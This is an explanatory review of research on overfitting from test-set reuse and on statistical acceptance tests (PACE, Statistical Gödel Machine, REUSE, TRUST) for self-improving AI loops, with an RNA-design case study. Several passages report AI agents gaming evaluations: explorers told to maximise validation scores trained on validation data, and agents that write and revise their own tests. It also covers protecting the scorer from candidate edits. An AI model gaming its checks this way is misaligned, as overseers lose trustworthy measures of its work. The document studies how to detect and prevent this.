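In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues compared two rankings from each of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Competitors could see the public ranking throughout, while the final ranking used a separate test set that was used only once. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

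There are several plausible reasons. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, point out that models tend to make the same predictions, so a thousand of them offer far fewer chances at a lucky score than a thousand random lists of predictions. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the possible overfitting shrinks when there are many classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. Blum and Hardt note that researchers who only check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are unknowingly using the Ladder.

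The size of the held-out set probably matters at least as much. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. On a yes-or-no test with that many images, the best score among 1,000 random guessers would be only 1.6 points above their true accuracy of 50%.

Self-modifying systems often have far fewer held-out items. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that most of the held-out sets in its authors' work contain four to eight cases, so one case changes the score by 12 to 25 points. On their largest suite, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, and they consider this the one result that supports a claim of generalisation. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases, which could easily be luck. ImageNet's good record does not show that sets this small can be reused safely.

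### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

The image and Kaggle studies concern human researchers. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested language-model agents that do machine learning research. They also tested their suspicion that reuse does little harm because successful strategies are short. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the resulting strategy is a brief list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate.

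In their experiments, an agent called the explorer edits a training program, trains a model and receives the model's score on a validation set, repeating this for up to several hundred rounds. The validation set is a selection set in the sense used here. A second agent reads the full record and condenses the strategy into a very short prompt. A third, the reproducer, receives only that prompt, some starter code and the training data, so it can't see the explorer's code or the validation set. All three run on Anthropic's Claude Opus.

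The eight tasks were predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, labelling the sentiment of sentences, classifying pictures from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, and training an image generator, a model of human preferences, and a language model. The validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, except the one for the language model, which had 5 million tokens of text. Each task also had a held-out set of the same size, which no agent could query, to check whether the gains were real. On all eight tasks, the validation and held-out scores rose together.

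Across the eight tasks, the explorers set a new best score 41 times. The reproducers, given prompts of 32 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), came within 5% of the explorer's score in 38 of those cases. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The reproducers could still reproduce one language-model strategy with about 30 unusual settings from a 16-token prompt, but not from an 8-token prompt, which left out details such as the batch size.

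The 5% criterion is lenient, though. On the sentiment task, reproducers with a blank prompt reached 91.1%, while the best explorers reached about 94%. That difference is less than 5% in relative terms, so a blank prompt would have counted as a successful reproduction. The same is true of the census task. The gene-expression task is a much better test, because a blank prompt reached 62% there and the explorers reached about 75%.

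In a second experiment, the explorer saw no scores and learned after each attempt only whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, its held-out performance matched or slightly exceeded that of the explorers that saw full scores. The agents apparently made little use of the exact numbers.

One-bit answers are safe only if few of them are yes, since the voting attack also uses one bit per submission. Bertran and colleagues set limits of 50 attempts and 7 improvements in advance. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so a search can reach its seventh in at most about 14 million ways, the number of ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 attempts. Specifying one of these histories takes 24 bits. With 5,000 validation items, a bound that covers every possible history puts the true accuracy within 4.7 percentage points of the measured accuracy,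 with 95% confidence. A sharper version of the bound reduces this margin to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the task and the stage of the search. The actual differences between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points. Sun and colleagues base their acceptance test, REUSE, on a similar count of possible histories.

With 64 validation items instead of 5,000, the 4.7 points become about 42.

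### Why a short description is evidence here

Wang and Buehler's system judged its theories of proteins by how briefly they described the data they were fitted to. In Bertran and colleagues' method, by contrast, the models' weights are fitted to the training data, and the score comes from validation items that had no part in that fit. The validation set can have influenced the reproducer's model only through the prompt, so the prompt's length limits how far the model can have adapted to those items. The validation score measures how well the model does on them. Both the length and the score are needed, because a short prompt can describe a poor strategy, and a high score with no limit on reuse could come from something like the voting attack.

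This also explains how a 32-token description can be enough for a network with millions of weights. The description needs to cover only what came from the validation set, which doesn't include the weights.

The prompt length gives only a weak formal guarantee. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt leaves a margin of about 20 points with 5,000 validation items and 6 points with 50,000. The guarantee also applies only to the reproducer's model, not to the explorer's. The one-bit experiment gives a stronger guarantee that applies to the explorer's own models.

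### When the agents cheat

If short prompts carry only real improvements, gains from exploiting the validation set should disappear when the results are reproduced from those prompts. Bertran and colleagues tested this by telling explorers to maximise validation performance by any means and letting them read the validation items. On some tasks they also made the validation set much smaller or added wrong labels. The explorers soon began training on the validation data.

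Of the 102 models that set a new best score in these runs, 38 did more than 10% better on validation data than on held-out data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer in all 38 cases, and in 6 of the other 64. The test detected every case of overfitting, with a false alarm rate of 9%.

The perfect detection rate reflects how easy these cases were to detect. The reproducers had no validation items to train on, so they could not have copied this kind of cheating. Because their scores stayed close to the explorer's held-out scores, a gap of more than 10% would almost always exceed the 5% limit. The test would miss the winner's curse in a large validation set, which is typically a few points. Bertran and colleagues say they did not try to model every subtle form of overuse.

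A further weakness is that the bounds assume none of the agents' knowledge of machine learning came from the validation items. A 32-token prompt is enough only because the reproducer already has a great deal of this knowledge. The assumption is doubtful for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the validation items are half of the standard test pictures. Researchers have spent years learning which methods score well on those pictures, and language models have been trained on their papers. The held-out set is the other half of the same pictures, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. Bertran and colleagues argue that the agents had not memorised the answers, because the explorers improved gradually and the reproducers failed when the prompts became too short. They accept that this isn't conclusive and suggest using data collected after the model was trained. Their gene-expression data, which a program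 generated for the study, comes closest to that, and the short prompts worked there in all four cases.

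## Which acceptance tests can certify a change?

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs no test items, because it changes its own code only after proving that the change is worth making. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof has to show that switching to the new code is more useful than keeping the current code and continuing to look for further proofs. The comparison therefore covers the machine's whole future, and the proof fails if waiting for a better change would be more useful.

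In principle, a system can prove that a change helps despite uncertainty, by proving that it raises expected reward under a probabilistic model, but that model is hard to get. To prove that a new prompt helps, the system would need a mathematical description of how a language model with billions of weights responds to English instructions, which nobody has.

Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical certificate, a test result that would be very unlikely if the change were no improvement. The certificate can be wrong with a small probability, which the developer chooses. It covers only one declared score, not the machine's whole future, and it is valid only if the items are sampled as the test requires.

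A Gödel machine may also rewrite its own proof search, if it can prove that this helps. A system that relies on a statistical test can't be allowed to edit that test, since it could then make any change pass. Wu and colleagues therefore put the scorer, the test items and the record of past tests in a protected layer that candidates can't change.

### What a test can guarantee

A 5% error rate sounds low, but a self-modification loop may run the same test hundreds of times. If it tests 100 candidates that are exactly as good as the incumbent, about five will pass, and it is almost certain that at least one will. Developers can choose between guarantees of different strength:

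- A per-decision guarantee limits the chance that any one candidate passes if it is no better than the incumbent. PACE gives this guarantee.
- A whole-run guarantee limits the chance that the run contains even one false acceptance. The Statistical Gödel Machine and REUSE give this guarantee.
- An error-share guarantee limits the expected share of bad changes among the accepted ones. TRUST gives this guarantee.

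A rule that rejects everything satisfies all of these, so the guarantee has to be weighed against the improvements that the test misses.

Some tests fall in between. In *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model proposes additions to its own harness, and the acceptance test corrects for the number of candidates in each generation. An addition meant for general use must also show a significant gain whichever benchmark is left out, so it can't pass because of a gain on just one benchmark.

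### PACE: betting on the candidate

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each decision as a series of bets. The incumbent and the candidate answer the same questions, and only the questions that exactly one of them gets right count. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets a fraction λ of their current wealth on the candidate each time. A win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ and a loss by 1 − λ, with λ set to 0.5. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as wealth reaches 20. If the questions run out first, the incumbent stays.

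A candidate that is no better than the incumbent wins at most half of the disagreements. The bets are then fair or worse, so the gambler's average wealth can't rise above 1. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were more than 5%, a gambler who stopped there would average more than 1, so the candidate passes at most 5% of the time.

Statisticians call this kind of wealth an e-value. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 when there is no improvement. The 5% limit holds however often the loop checks the wealth, so the loop can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test can't be used this way, because each extra check adds another chance of a lucky result.

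Reaching 20 takes at least eight wins, since 1.5⁷ is 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is 25.6. It takes ten wins if there is one loss, and thirteen if there are three. ZayxShawn's main experiments used 40 questions, so if each question counts once, a candidate must lead by at least eight questions, or 20 percentage points, to pass.

More questions don't always help a better candidate pass. Suppose the two versions disagree on 10% of questions and the candidate's true accuracy is 2 points higher, so it wins 60% of the disagreements. If each stake is half of current wealth, a loss cancels about 1.7 wins, and wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. This candidate would usually fail even with unlimited questions. With stakes of one fifth, wealth would typically reach 20 after about 150 disagreements, or 1,500 questions.

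The 5% limit also assumes that the questions had no influence on the candidate. ZayxShawn's loop breaks this assumption by adaptively reusing the same 40 questions in every round. ZayxShawn argues that testing every decision at 5% keeps the problem small in practice, but accepts that the theorem doesn't cover such reuse.

In one experiment, ZayxShawn put a deliberately harmful instruction in the prompt of small Qwen2.5 models that solve GSM8K problems, so the proposer could make a large improvement by deleting it. The greedy rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not raise accuracy on 120 separate questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement in each of its five runs. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules raised accuracy by about 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy rule 54, but the greedy rule's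 results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE. The planted improvement was so large that almost any reasonable test would have found it. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, the greedy rule gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly from run to run. The greedy rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE averaged less than one. Between 72% and 100% of the greedy rule's changes failed to raise accuracy on the separate questions. Many of these changes seem to have been useless rather than harmful, because the largest model finished with the same accuracy it started with. The smallest model, however, lost 4.9 points.

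### The Statistical Gödel Machine: an error budget

To limit the chance of even one false acceptance, Wu and colleagues divide an error budget among the tests. If the whole budget is δ, the k-th test may wrongly accept a candidate with probability at most

αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)].

With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these shares never add up to more than δ, even if the run never ends. The chance that at least one test goes wrong is at most the sum of the tests' individual chances, so it is at most 5%.

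With a betting test, the k-th candidate passes when wealth reaches 1/αₖ, which is 40 for the first test and 2,200 for the tenth. If each bet stakes half the current wealth, the first candidate would need ten straight wins and the tenth would need 19. Wu and colleagues also split the starting money between several gamblers, who stake from 10% to 75% of their wealth, and add up the results. The game stays fair, and the test can detect both small and large improvements.

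Every test uses its share of the budget, whether or not the candidate passes. Restarting the program must not reset the count, because the budget would then no longer limit anything.

The budget doesn't solve the problem of reuse, because each test still needs items that had no influence on the candidate. Suppose the versions disagree on 10% of items and each test should have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain. The first test then needs about 1,950 items and the tenth about 4,300. All ten tests together need about 35,000 fresh items.

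Wu and colleagues used a fixed pool of pictures in their experiment with a real neural network. They trained an image classifier on 100 ImageNet categories, then tried continuing the training at lower learning rates. Each test drew 25,000 pictures at random from the same pool of 49,968, allowing repeats. The first candidate did better than the incumbent on 3,941 pictures and worse on 954, a gain of 11.9 points, so the system adopted it. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development pictures, but in the test it did better on 401 and worse on 405, so the system kept the incumbent. On 12,804 separate pictures, the adopted version was 12.0 points better than the original, and the rejected one was only 0.04 points better than the version it would have replaced.

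New random draws keep the test valid for average accuracy on the pool, however often the system uses it. But a system can improve on the pool and nowhere else. The competitor who scored 60% on the leaderboard without reading the questions does get 60% of those questions right, so her answers could pass this test. Wu and colleagues say that the certificate doesn't extend to new pictures. It also applies only to the trained network, and the same training recipe might do worse in another run.

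They measured how many real improvements a whole-run guarantee loses, using simulations where they knew the true effect of each change. In one setting, the best available changes won 55% of their comparisons with the incumbent. Testing every candidate at 5% led to a false acceptance in 3.95% of runs, and the shrinking budget reduced this to 0.15%. But it also reduced the number of real improvements accepted from 1.30 per run to 0.32. Almost all the false acceptances it prevented were changes with no effect, so the system gave up three-quarters of its improvements mainly to avoid harmless changes.

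A better test would recover only part of this loss. By the tenth test, the system had a 4.6% chance of accepting one of the best changes after 512 comparisons. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test with the same error limit and number of comparisons could raise that chance above 14.6%. They also prove that a system with such a budget will eventually stop accepting changes if each test has a fixed maximum number of win-or-lose comparisons, even if the proposer keeps finding improvements.

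The budget compared well with a very loose rule in a simulation with numerical integration. The loose rule accepted any gain on eight sampled tasks, and it made at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no harmful changes and solved 77.7% of tasks at the end, compared with 75.8% for the loose rule, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each candidate at the 5% level also avoided harmful changes, and it used slightly fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

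In an earlier version of their article, from October 2025, Wu and colleagues marked changes on CIFAR-10 and on a simulated lunar landing as accepted. They no longer count these changes as certified in the revised article, because the plotted lower bounds on the gains were below zero.

### REUSE: counting the possible histories

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, keeps the whole-run guarantee while using the same selection set in every round by restricting the feedback the proposer receives from that set. After each round, the proposer receives the identity of the accepted candidate, if any, but no scores or individual results. It can use a separate development set without restriction.

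Suppose that the proposer writes K candidates per round and that the loop has accepted p changes before round t. The number of possible histories is

C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ,

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds with an acceptance, and Kᵖ allows for any of the K candidates to have won in each of them. Given the starting system, the development data and the proposer's random choices, each history leads to one particular incumbent and K particular candidates. In principle, one could write out all these candidates before drawing the selection set. The set affects only which of them the loop meets, so a test that is safe for the entire list is safe for the actual run. The Ladder's proof uses the same idea.

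REUSE therefore gives each comparison the error level

δ(t, p) = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹],

where α is the error budget for the whole run. The first two factors divide the budget among the rounds and the possible numbers of acceptances. The rest divides it among the histories and the K candidates. REUSE spends part of each level on the decision, and the rest on a lower bound for the size of the gain. Adding up these bounds gives a running minimum for the system's total improvement.

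The decision uses a sign test. If the versions disagree on M items, the p-value is the probability of getting at least as many heads in M fair coin tosses as the candidate has wins. The candidate passes if the p-value is low enough. When the decision gets half of the error level, the smallest gain that the test reliably detects is about

√(2dL/n), with L = ln(2/δ(t, p)),

where n is the number of items and d is the share on which the versions disagree. With many items, gains clearly above this size nearly always pass, while gains clearly below it nearly always fail.

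For example, suppose a system has reached round 50 after five acceptances, with eight candidates per round and an error budget of 0.05. The acceptances could have fallen in about 1.9 million sets of rounds. Each could have been any of eight candidates, so there are 8⁵ times as many possible histories, or about 62 billion. The error level for one comparison is then about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹, and L is 42.2. If the versions disagree on 10% of items, the smallest detectable gain is about 2.9 points with 10,000 items and 6.5 points with 2,000.

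Drawing 10,000 fresh items in every round would make the history count unnecessary. That would remove 25 of the 42.2 and lower the smallest detectable gain to 1.9 points. In this example, reuse therefore raises the smallest detectable gain by about one point and saves 49 sets of 10,000 items. Some loss of sensitivity is unavoidable with reuse. For one natural class of tests, Sun and colleagues prove that if the thresholds rise much more slowly than they do here, a proposer that sees only the decisions can almost surely get a false change accepted.

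Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on the forest-cover task, where a language model proposed up to eight changes to a prediction program in each of 200 rounds. They counted an acceptance as false if the accepted change did not raise held-out accuracy. The table shows results from 30 runs for each size of selection set.

| Rule | Final held-out gain with 2,000 / 10,000 items (points) | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in 30 runs |
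|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 7.04 / 7.19 | 13.0 / 14.2 | 75 / 71 |
| Evolutionary search ("Elite") | 6.72 / 6.85 | 14.3 / 13.7 | 89 / 59 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 / 7.23 | 6.4 / 8.1 | 4 / 3 |
| 5% divided among 1,600 comparisons | 2.35 / 6.90 | 1.3 / 6.5 | 0 / 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 / 7.19 | 3.2 / 5.9 | 0 / 0 |

The evolutionary search with 2,000 items had the highest rate of false acceptances, at 20.7%. REUSE had none in about 270 acceptances. REUSE and the greedy rule had the same final gain, so the greedy rule's false acceptances did little lasting damage.

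The experiment also doesn't show that counting histories was necessary. Dividing the 5% evenly among the 1,600 possible comparisons prevented every false acceptance too, although that method ignores reuse. Even the separate 5% tests made only seven false acceptances in 60 runs. (Sun and colleagues call that rule "PACE-style", but it is a fixed-sample test, not PACE's betting rule.) False acceptances were probably rare because most candidates were clearly worse than the incumbent, and the chance of a false acceptance is close to 5% only when the two are about equally good.

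It's less clear why REUSE gained 7.0 points with 2,000 items when the evenly divided budget gained only 2.4. With eight candidates per round, REUSE requires stronger evidence than the evenly divided budget after accepting one change, so looser thresholds can explain at most the first acceptance. The two rules presumably tested different candidates later in their runs.

### TRUST: limiting the share of bad changes

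A whole-run guarantee counts a run as a failure if it has one false acceptance among 50 good ones. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the share of bad changes instead. Their method, TRUST, controls the false evolution rate, which is the expected value of

(accepted changes that lose at least ε) / (all accepted changes),

taken as zero if the system accepts nothing. The tolerance ε makes this a test of whether a change is acceptable, not whether it is an improvement. In the main experiments, ε is 10 points and the limit on the rate is 30%. The guarantee thus allows 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lose 10 points or more, and places no limit on changes that lose 9.

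TRUST starts with a budget equal to the limit and spends part of it in each round. If it spends c in round t, it tests the candidate at the error level

αₜ = c × (number of changes accepted so far + 1),

up to a fixed maximum. By default it divides the budget equally, so with a limit of 30% and 30 rounds it spends 0.01 per round. The error level is 1% in the first round and would be 6% after five acceptances. With REUSE, each acceptance makes the next one harder, but with TRUST it makes the next one easier, because one error among many acceptances is a small share.

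In the proof, a false acceptance in round t adds at most 1/(number accepted so far + 1) to the final share, because the final number of acceptances is at least as large as that denominator. A false acceptance happens with probability at most αₜ, so the expected addition is at most the product of the two bounds, which is c. Summed over all rounds, these amounts are no more than the limit.

A language model reads the candidate and the record of earlier rounds, and can raise or lower how much of the budget TRUST spends. It does this before the test, so bad advice can waste the budget but can't invalidate the guarantee.

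The test itself is another series of bets. TRUST converts the difference D between the two versions' scores on a task into Y = (1 + D)/2, which averages 0.45 for a candidate that is exactly 10 points worse. Each task multiplies wealth by

1 + η(Y − u)/u,

where η is the fraction staked and u is 0.45 plus a correction for reuse. The candidate passes when wealth reaches 1/αₜ. If both versions get the same score, Y is 0.5, which is above 0.45, so wealth grows. With stakes of one half, 86 such ties in a row on fresh tasks would multiply wealth by 100, enough to pass in the first round. A change that does nothing can therefore pass, as the tolerance intends.

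The correction for reuse is the weakest part of the argument. TRUST draws its tasks from the same pool of 200 in every round, so it soon has few fresh tasks left. It raises u by β times the probability that the next task is reused, and β is 0.01 in the main experiments. The guarantee assumes that this increase is enough. For a candidate that is really 10 points worse, this means that reused tasks can inflate its score by at most 2 points, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

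Gao and colleagues don't derive this limit, and they leave open how to find the right value of β from data. In late rounds, Hu and Tang's selection scores overstated gains by 7.2 points with 64 items and 1.7 with 256. These figures include luck in picking the winner, so they measure a slightly different bias, but 2 points seems to leave little margin for 200 tasks. A determined proposer could cause a much larger bias, as the leaderboard competitor shows. The only value of β certain to be large enough is 0.55, and at that value no result on a reused task could count in a candidate's favour.

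REUSE withholds the feedback that would let a proposer adapt to individual items, and needs no assumption about how strongly the proposer adapts. TRUST instead lets the proposer see summaries of errors and failed cases, and assumes that the resulting bias is small.

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST with two language models on three benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several documents), DROP and APPS (programming problems). They did five runs for each of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and in each run the system revised its own harness for 30 rounds. Each benchmark had 300 separate test tasks. The table averages the results over the six combinations. It counts every accepted change that did not improve the test score, which is a stricter standard than the guarantee.

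| Rule | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that did not improve the score | Improving candidates that the rule accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

The 2.78% comes from two of TRUST's 30 runs. In the other 28, every change it accepted raised the test score. The greedy rule's 45.59% is harder to interpret, because with 300 test tasks, a change that has almost no effect is about as likely to lower the score as to raise it. A rule that accepts many small changes will therefore have a high error share even if none of them does much harm. The greedy rule's errors did do some harm, though, since its systems at some point fell an average of 5.0 points below an earlier score, compared with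 0.05 points for TRUST.

The Statistical Gödel Machine had almost no chance of accepting a change here, because with 200 tasks and the budget described earlier, the Hoeffding test requires a measured gain of more than 19 points even in the first round. The more efficient paired and betting tests in Wu and colleagues' revised article might have accepted more changes.

In another comparison, Gao and colleagues varied β on HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without a correction for reuse, 23% of accepted changes failed to improve the score, compared with 10% at β = 0.01 and none at β = 0.03. The final gain was 11.0 points without the correction and 11.6 at β = 0.01, a difference smaller than the standard error.

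### Fewer errors without a better result

Hu and Tang compared final accuracy and found that none of their stricter rules beat the greedy rule with 16 items. The later experiments seem to contradict this because their clearest results are about the number of false acceptances, but they disagree much less on final performance. REUSE tied with the greedy rule, as did PACE with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. TRUST averaged 1.2 points higher than the greedy rule, but the greedy rule finished ahead in two of the six settings, by 4.8 points on DROP with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 1.5 on APPS with Qwen-3.8-Flash.

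The strict rules also had more data or a larger improvement to detect. Sun and colleagues had at least 2,000 items, and ZayxShawn planted an improvement of more than 50 points. McNemar's test had almost no chance of accepting a moderate gain on Hu and Tang's 16 questions.

Missing an improvement does little harm if the proposer soon generates a similar one. TRUST rejected about 86% of the improving candidates and still had the highest average gain, presumably because many of those candidates offered similar benefits. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, however, the gains from different changes add up, so every missed improvement lowers the final result.

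The greedy rule may also behave differently when the noise changes from round to round. Hu and Tang's loops reused the same questions, so lock-in blocked most later candidates, good or bad. ZayxShawn's models gave partly random answers, and Gao and colleagues' loops drew new samples from their 200 tasks. Under those conditions an incumbent's lucky score does not last, and the greedy rule keeps accepting changes. A strict test would therefore be more necessary in these loops than in Hu and Tang's, although no experiment has compared the two conditions directly.

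A strict test can be worth using even when it doesn't raise the final score. With 2,000 items, REUSE reached the same accuracy as the greedy rule after about 3 changes per run instead of 13. Making fewer changes helps if a person has to review each one, or if a change might affect behaviour that the score doesn't measure.

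## What if the scorer itself is wrong?

An acceptance test such as REUSE or PACE limits how often a system accepts a change that doesn't raise its score, whatever the scorer is. If the scorer is a program that predicts how a molecule will fold, a certified gain is a gain in predicted folding, and the molecules may fold no better in a test tube.

### Held-out items and held-out scorers

Let s be the scorer that the loop uses, and s* the standard that the developer cares about. The gain on the selection set then exceeds the real gain by

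(gain on the selection set by s − gain on held-out items by s)

\+ (gain on held-out items by s − gain on held-out items by s*).

The first bracket is the overstatement from luck and reuse, and the second comes from the scorer's errors. The second doesn't shrink as the held-out set grows, because the system benefits from the same errors on new items. Measuring it requires a held-out scorer, one whose scores influenced neither the proposals nor the choices among them. Ideally this would be s* itself. Any other scorer helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of s.

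Search can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose that one random sequence in 1,000 folds as required, and that a predictor passes all of these but also 1% of the others. The predictor classifies about 99% of sequences correctly. But a search that tries random sequences until one passes will return a wrong one about 91% of the time, because false passes outnumber true ones by about ten to one. A search that learns which sequences the predictor tends to pass can return wrong ones even more often.

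### Designing RNA for a predictor

Chen and colleagues measured this kind of error in RNA design. An RNA molecule is a chain of bases, each of which is A, C, G or U. Some bases bond in pairs, mainly A with U and C with G, and these bonds fold the chain. In a simple fold, the pairs nest like brackets. In a pseudoknot they cross, as when position 1 pairs with position 12 and position 6 pairs with position 20. A designer starts from a target list of pairs and looks for a sequence that forms those pairs when it folds.

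Chen and colleagues' program worked on 60 natural pseudoknots from a database. For each one, it designed a sequence for the nested pairs, filled in the crossing pairs with matching bases, and then kept changing bases to try to make a folding predictor called pKiss predict the target structure. A design passed only if its predicted pairs exactly matched the target's. The program solved 43 of the 60 targets.

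The researchers then ran two predictors that the program had never used, ProbKnot and ShapeKnots, on its designs and on those from DesiRNA, an existing tool that searches for sequences whose target fold has low energy. DesiRNA's designs passed pKiss on the same 43 targets.

| Designs that passed, out of the same 43 | pKiss | ProbKnot | ShapeKnots | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that optimised pKiss | 43 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
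| DesiRNA | 43 | 26 | 1 | 0 |

Testing on new targets would not have revealed the problem without a held-out scorer. Chen and colleagues also generated 100 artificial pseudoknots and ran the program five times on each. All 500 designs passed pKiss, but only 9 passed all three predictors.

The drop from 43 to 1 is large, but a ratio based on a single surviving design is unreliable. The paired comparison under ProbKnot is much more reliable. Only DesiRNA's design passed on 25 of the 43 targets, and only the program's passed on one. If the two methods were equally good by ProbKnot's standard, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 1 in 1.2 million by McNemar's test.

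Chen and colleagues also used sealed commitments. For each target, the program settles on one design and stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint that would change if the design did, before anyone runs the held-out predictor. Otherwise the program or its developers could try several designs on that predictor and report the best, making the predictor part of the selection. A commitment prevents anyone from hiding the result of overfitting to pKiss, but it can't stop the program from overfitting. The researchers have no timestamped record of their analysis plan, however, so readers have to trust them about which comparisons they fixed beforehand.

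### What caused the difference

The obvious explanation is that the program had learned to exploit pKiss's mistakes. The experiment fits this but doesn't prove it, because DesiRNA also differs from the program in search method, energy model and the amount of computation it uses. Chen and colleagues therefore call the result an association.

ShapeKnots complicates the picture further, since it passed only one of DesiRNA's designs and three of the program's. DesiRNA's designs are therefore not robust in general. They do well under ProbKnot, perhaps because both tools rely on the same measured energies for neighbouring base pairs. (Chen and colleagues say in one passage that ShapeKnots does not share these energies, and elsewhere that all three predictors do.)

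A second version of the program comes closer to a controlled test. It accepts a design only if the design passes both pKiss and ProbKnot, which leaves ShapeKnots as the held-out scorer. In 528 matched runs where each version met its own standard, 48 designs from the new version and 22 from the old one passed ShapeKnots. Requiring designs to pass two predictors seems to help, although the new version also made 2.3 times as many calls to pKiss.

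Guiding the search added little. When the researchers removed the guidance and let the search run until a design passed both predictors, just as many designs passed all three predictors, an average of 4 out of 60. Many of the targets were also easy by pKiss's standard. For 30 of the 43 targets that the original program solved, at least one of 60 random sequences with suitable bases in the paired positions would also have passed.

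### How much a second predictor adds

A second predictor is strong evidence only if it makes different mistakes. Chen and colleagues checked this on 80 natural RNAs with known pseudoknots. pKiss recovered the crossing pairs in 16 of them, ShapeKnots in 9 and ProbKnot in 3. Predictors that fail this often will agree most of the time by default, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

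Cohen's kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For pKiss and ShapeKnots it was 0.673 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.88). The two programs agreed on 73 of the 80 RNAs, where chance would give about 59. These counts are possible only if pKiss also recovered all nine of the RNAs that ShapeKnots did, so ShapeKnots recovered no natural RNA that pKiss missed.

ShapeKnots recovered 9 of the 16 natural pseudoknots that pKiss got right, but passed only 3 of the 43 designs that the program had optimised for pKiss. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a design had to match every pair and a natural RNA only the crossing ones. Still, they suggest that two scorers can agree well on ordinary items but badly on items that a search has tuned to one of them. Anyone who measures agreement only on ordinary items, as is usual, could miss this problem.

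A design that fails one of the predictors may still fold correctly, because all three together recovered only one of the 80 natural pseudoknots. Nobody has made the designed molecules and measured their folds, so the true number of successes among the 43 is unknown and could be well above 1.

### Procedures that did carry over

A test that almost nothing passes might be insensitive. To check this, Chen and colleagues needed a method that did better. They had asked six language models to write their own design procedures from basic operations, and two of the procedures, by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, ran without failures. Both optimise pKiss and ProbKnot, like the second version of the researchers' program, and neither uses ShapeKnots.

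In 951 matched runs, a model-written procedure and the researchers' program both satisfied the two optimised predictors on the same target. ShapeKnots passed 29.3% of the model-written procedures' designs and 9.5% of the program's. These runs cover at most 60 targets, so they are far from independent. Treating them as independent gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁷, while grouping them by target gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is statistically significant in both tests, and its 95% interval runs from 10.8 to 29.7 percentage points.

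Extra searching can't be the reason, because the model-written procedures called pKiss only about 28 and 13 times per target, compared with 128 for the researchers' program. Another possible reason was that the model-written designs had fewer stretches that could pair with the wrong part of the chain, since designs with fewer such stretches were more likely to pass ShapeKnots. But when the researchers changed their own program to avoid these stretches, its pass rate fell from 10.8% to 9.0%. None of the other changes they copied into the program raised the rate appreciably either. So a held-out scorer can be evidence that one procedure does better than another without showing which part of the better procedure is responsible.

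The other four model-written procedures timed out on 19 to 32 of the 60 targets, and Chen and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. The result may therefore not hold for model-written procedures in general.

### When a system writes its own tests

pKiss at least stayed the same while the program searched. A coding agent often writes its own tests as well as the code they check, and can then change both. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied this with Atari video games. A language model writes a program that plays a game, along with tests for that program. It rewrites both in each of ten rounds, after reading the code and the test results. The researchers separately run the program on hidden games, where the controls behave slightly differently, for instance by sometimes repeating the previous action.

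Seven models each worked on five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 did worse than random play on the hidden games. Nine of those 15 are clearer failures than the six in Pong, where random play scores −20.7 and the worst possible score is −21, so doing worse than random means little.

The high self-scores may be accurate. A program can pass a test that checks only whether the paddle moves towards the ball and still lose the game. Part of the gap might also have remained if someone else had written the tests, because the hidden games had different controls.

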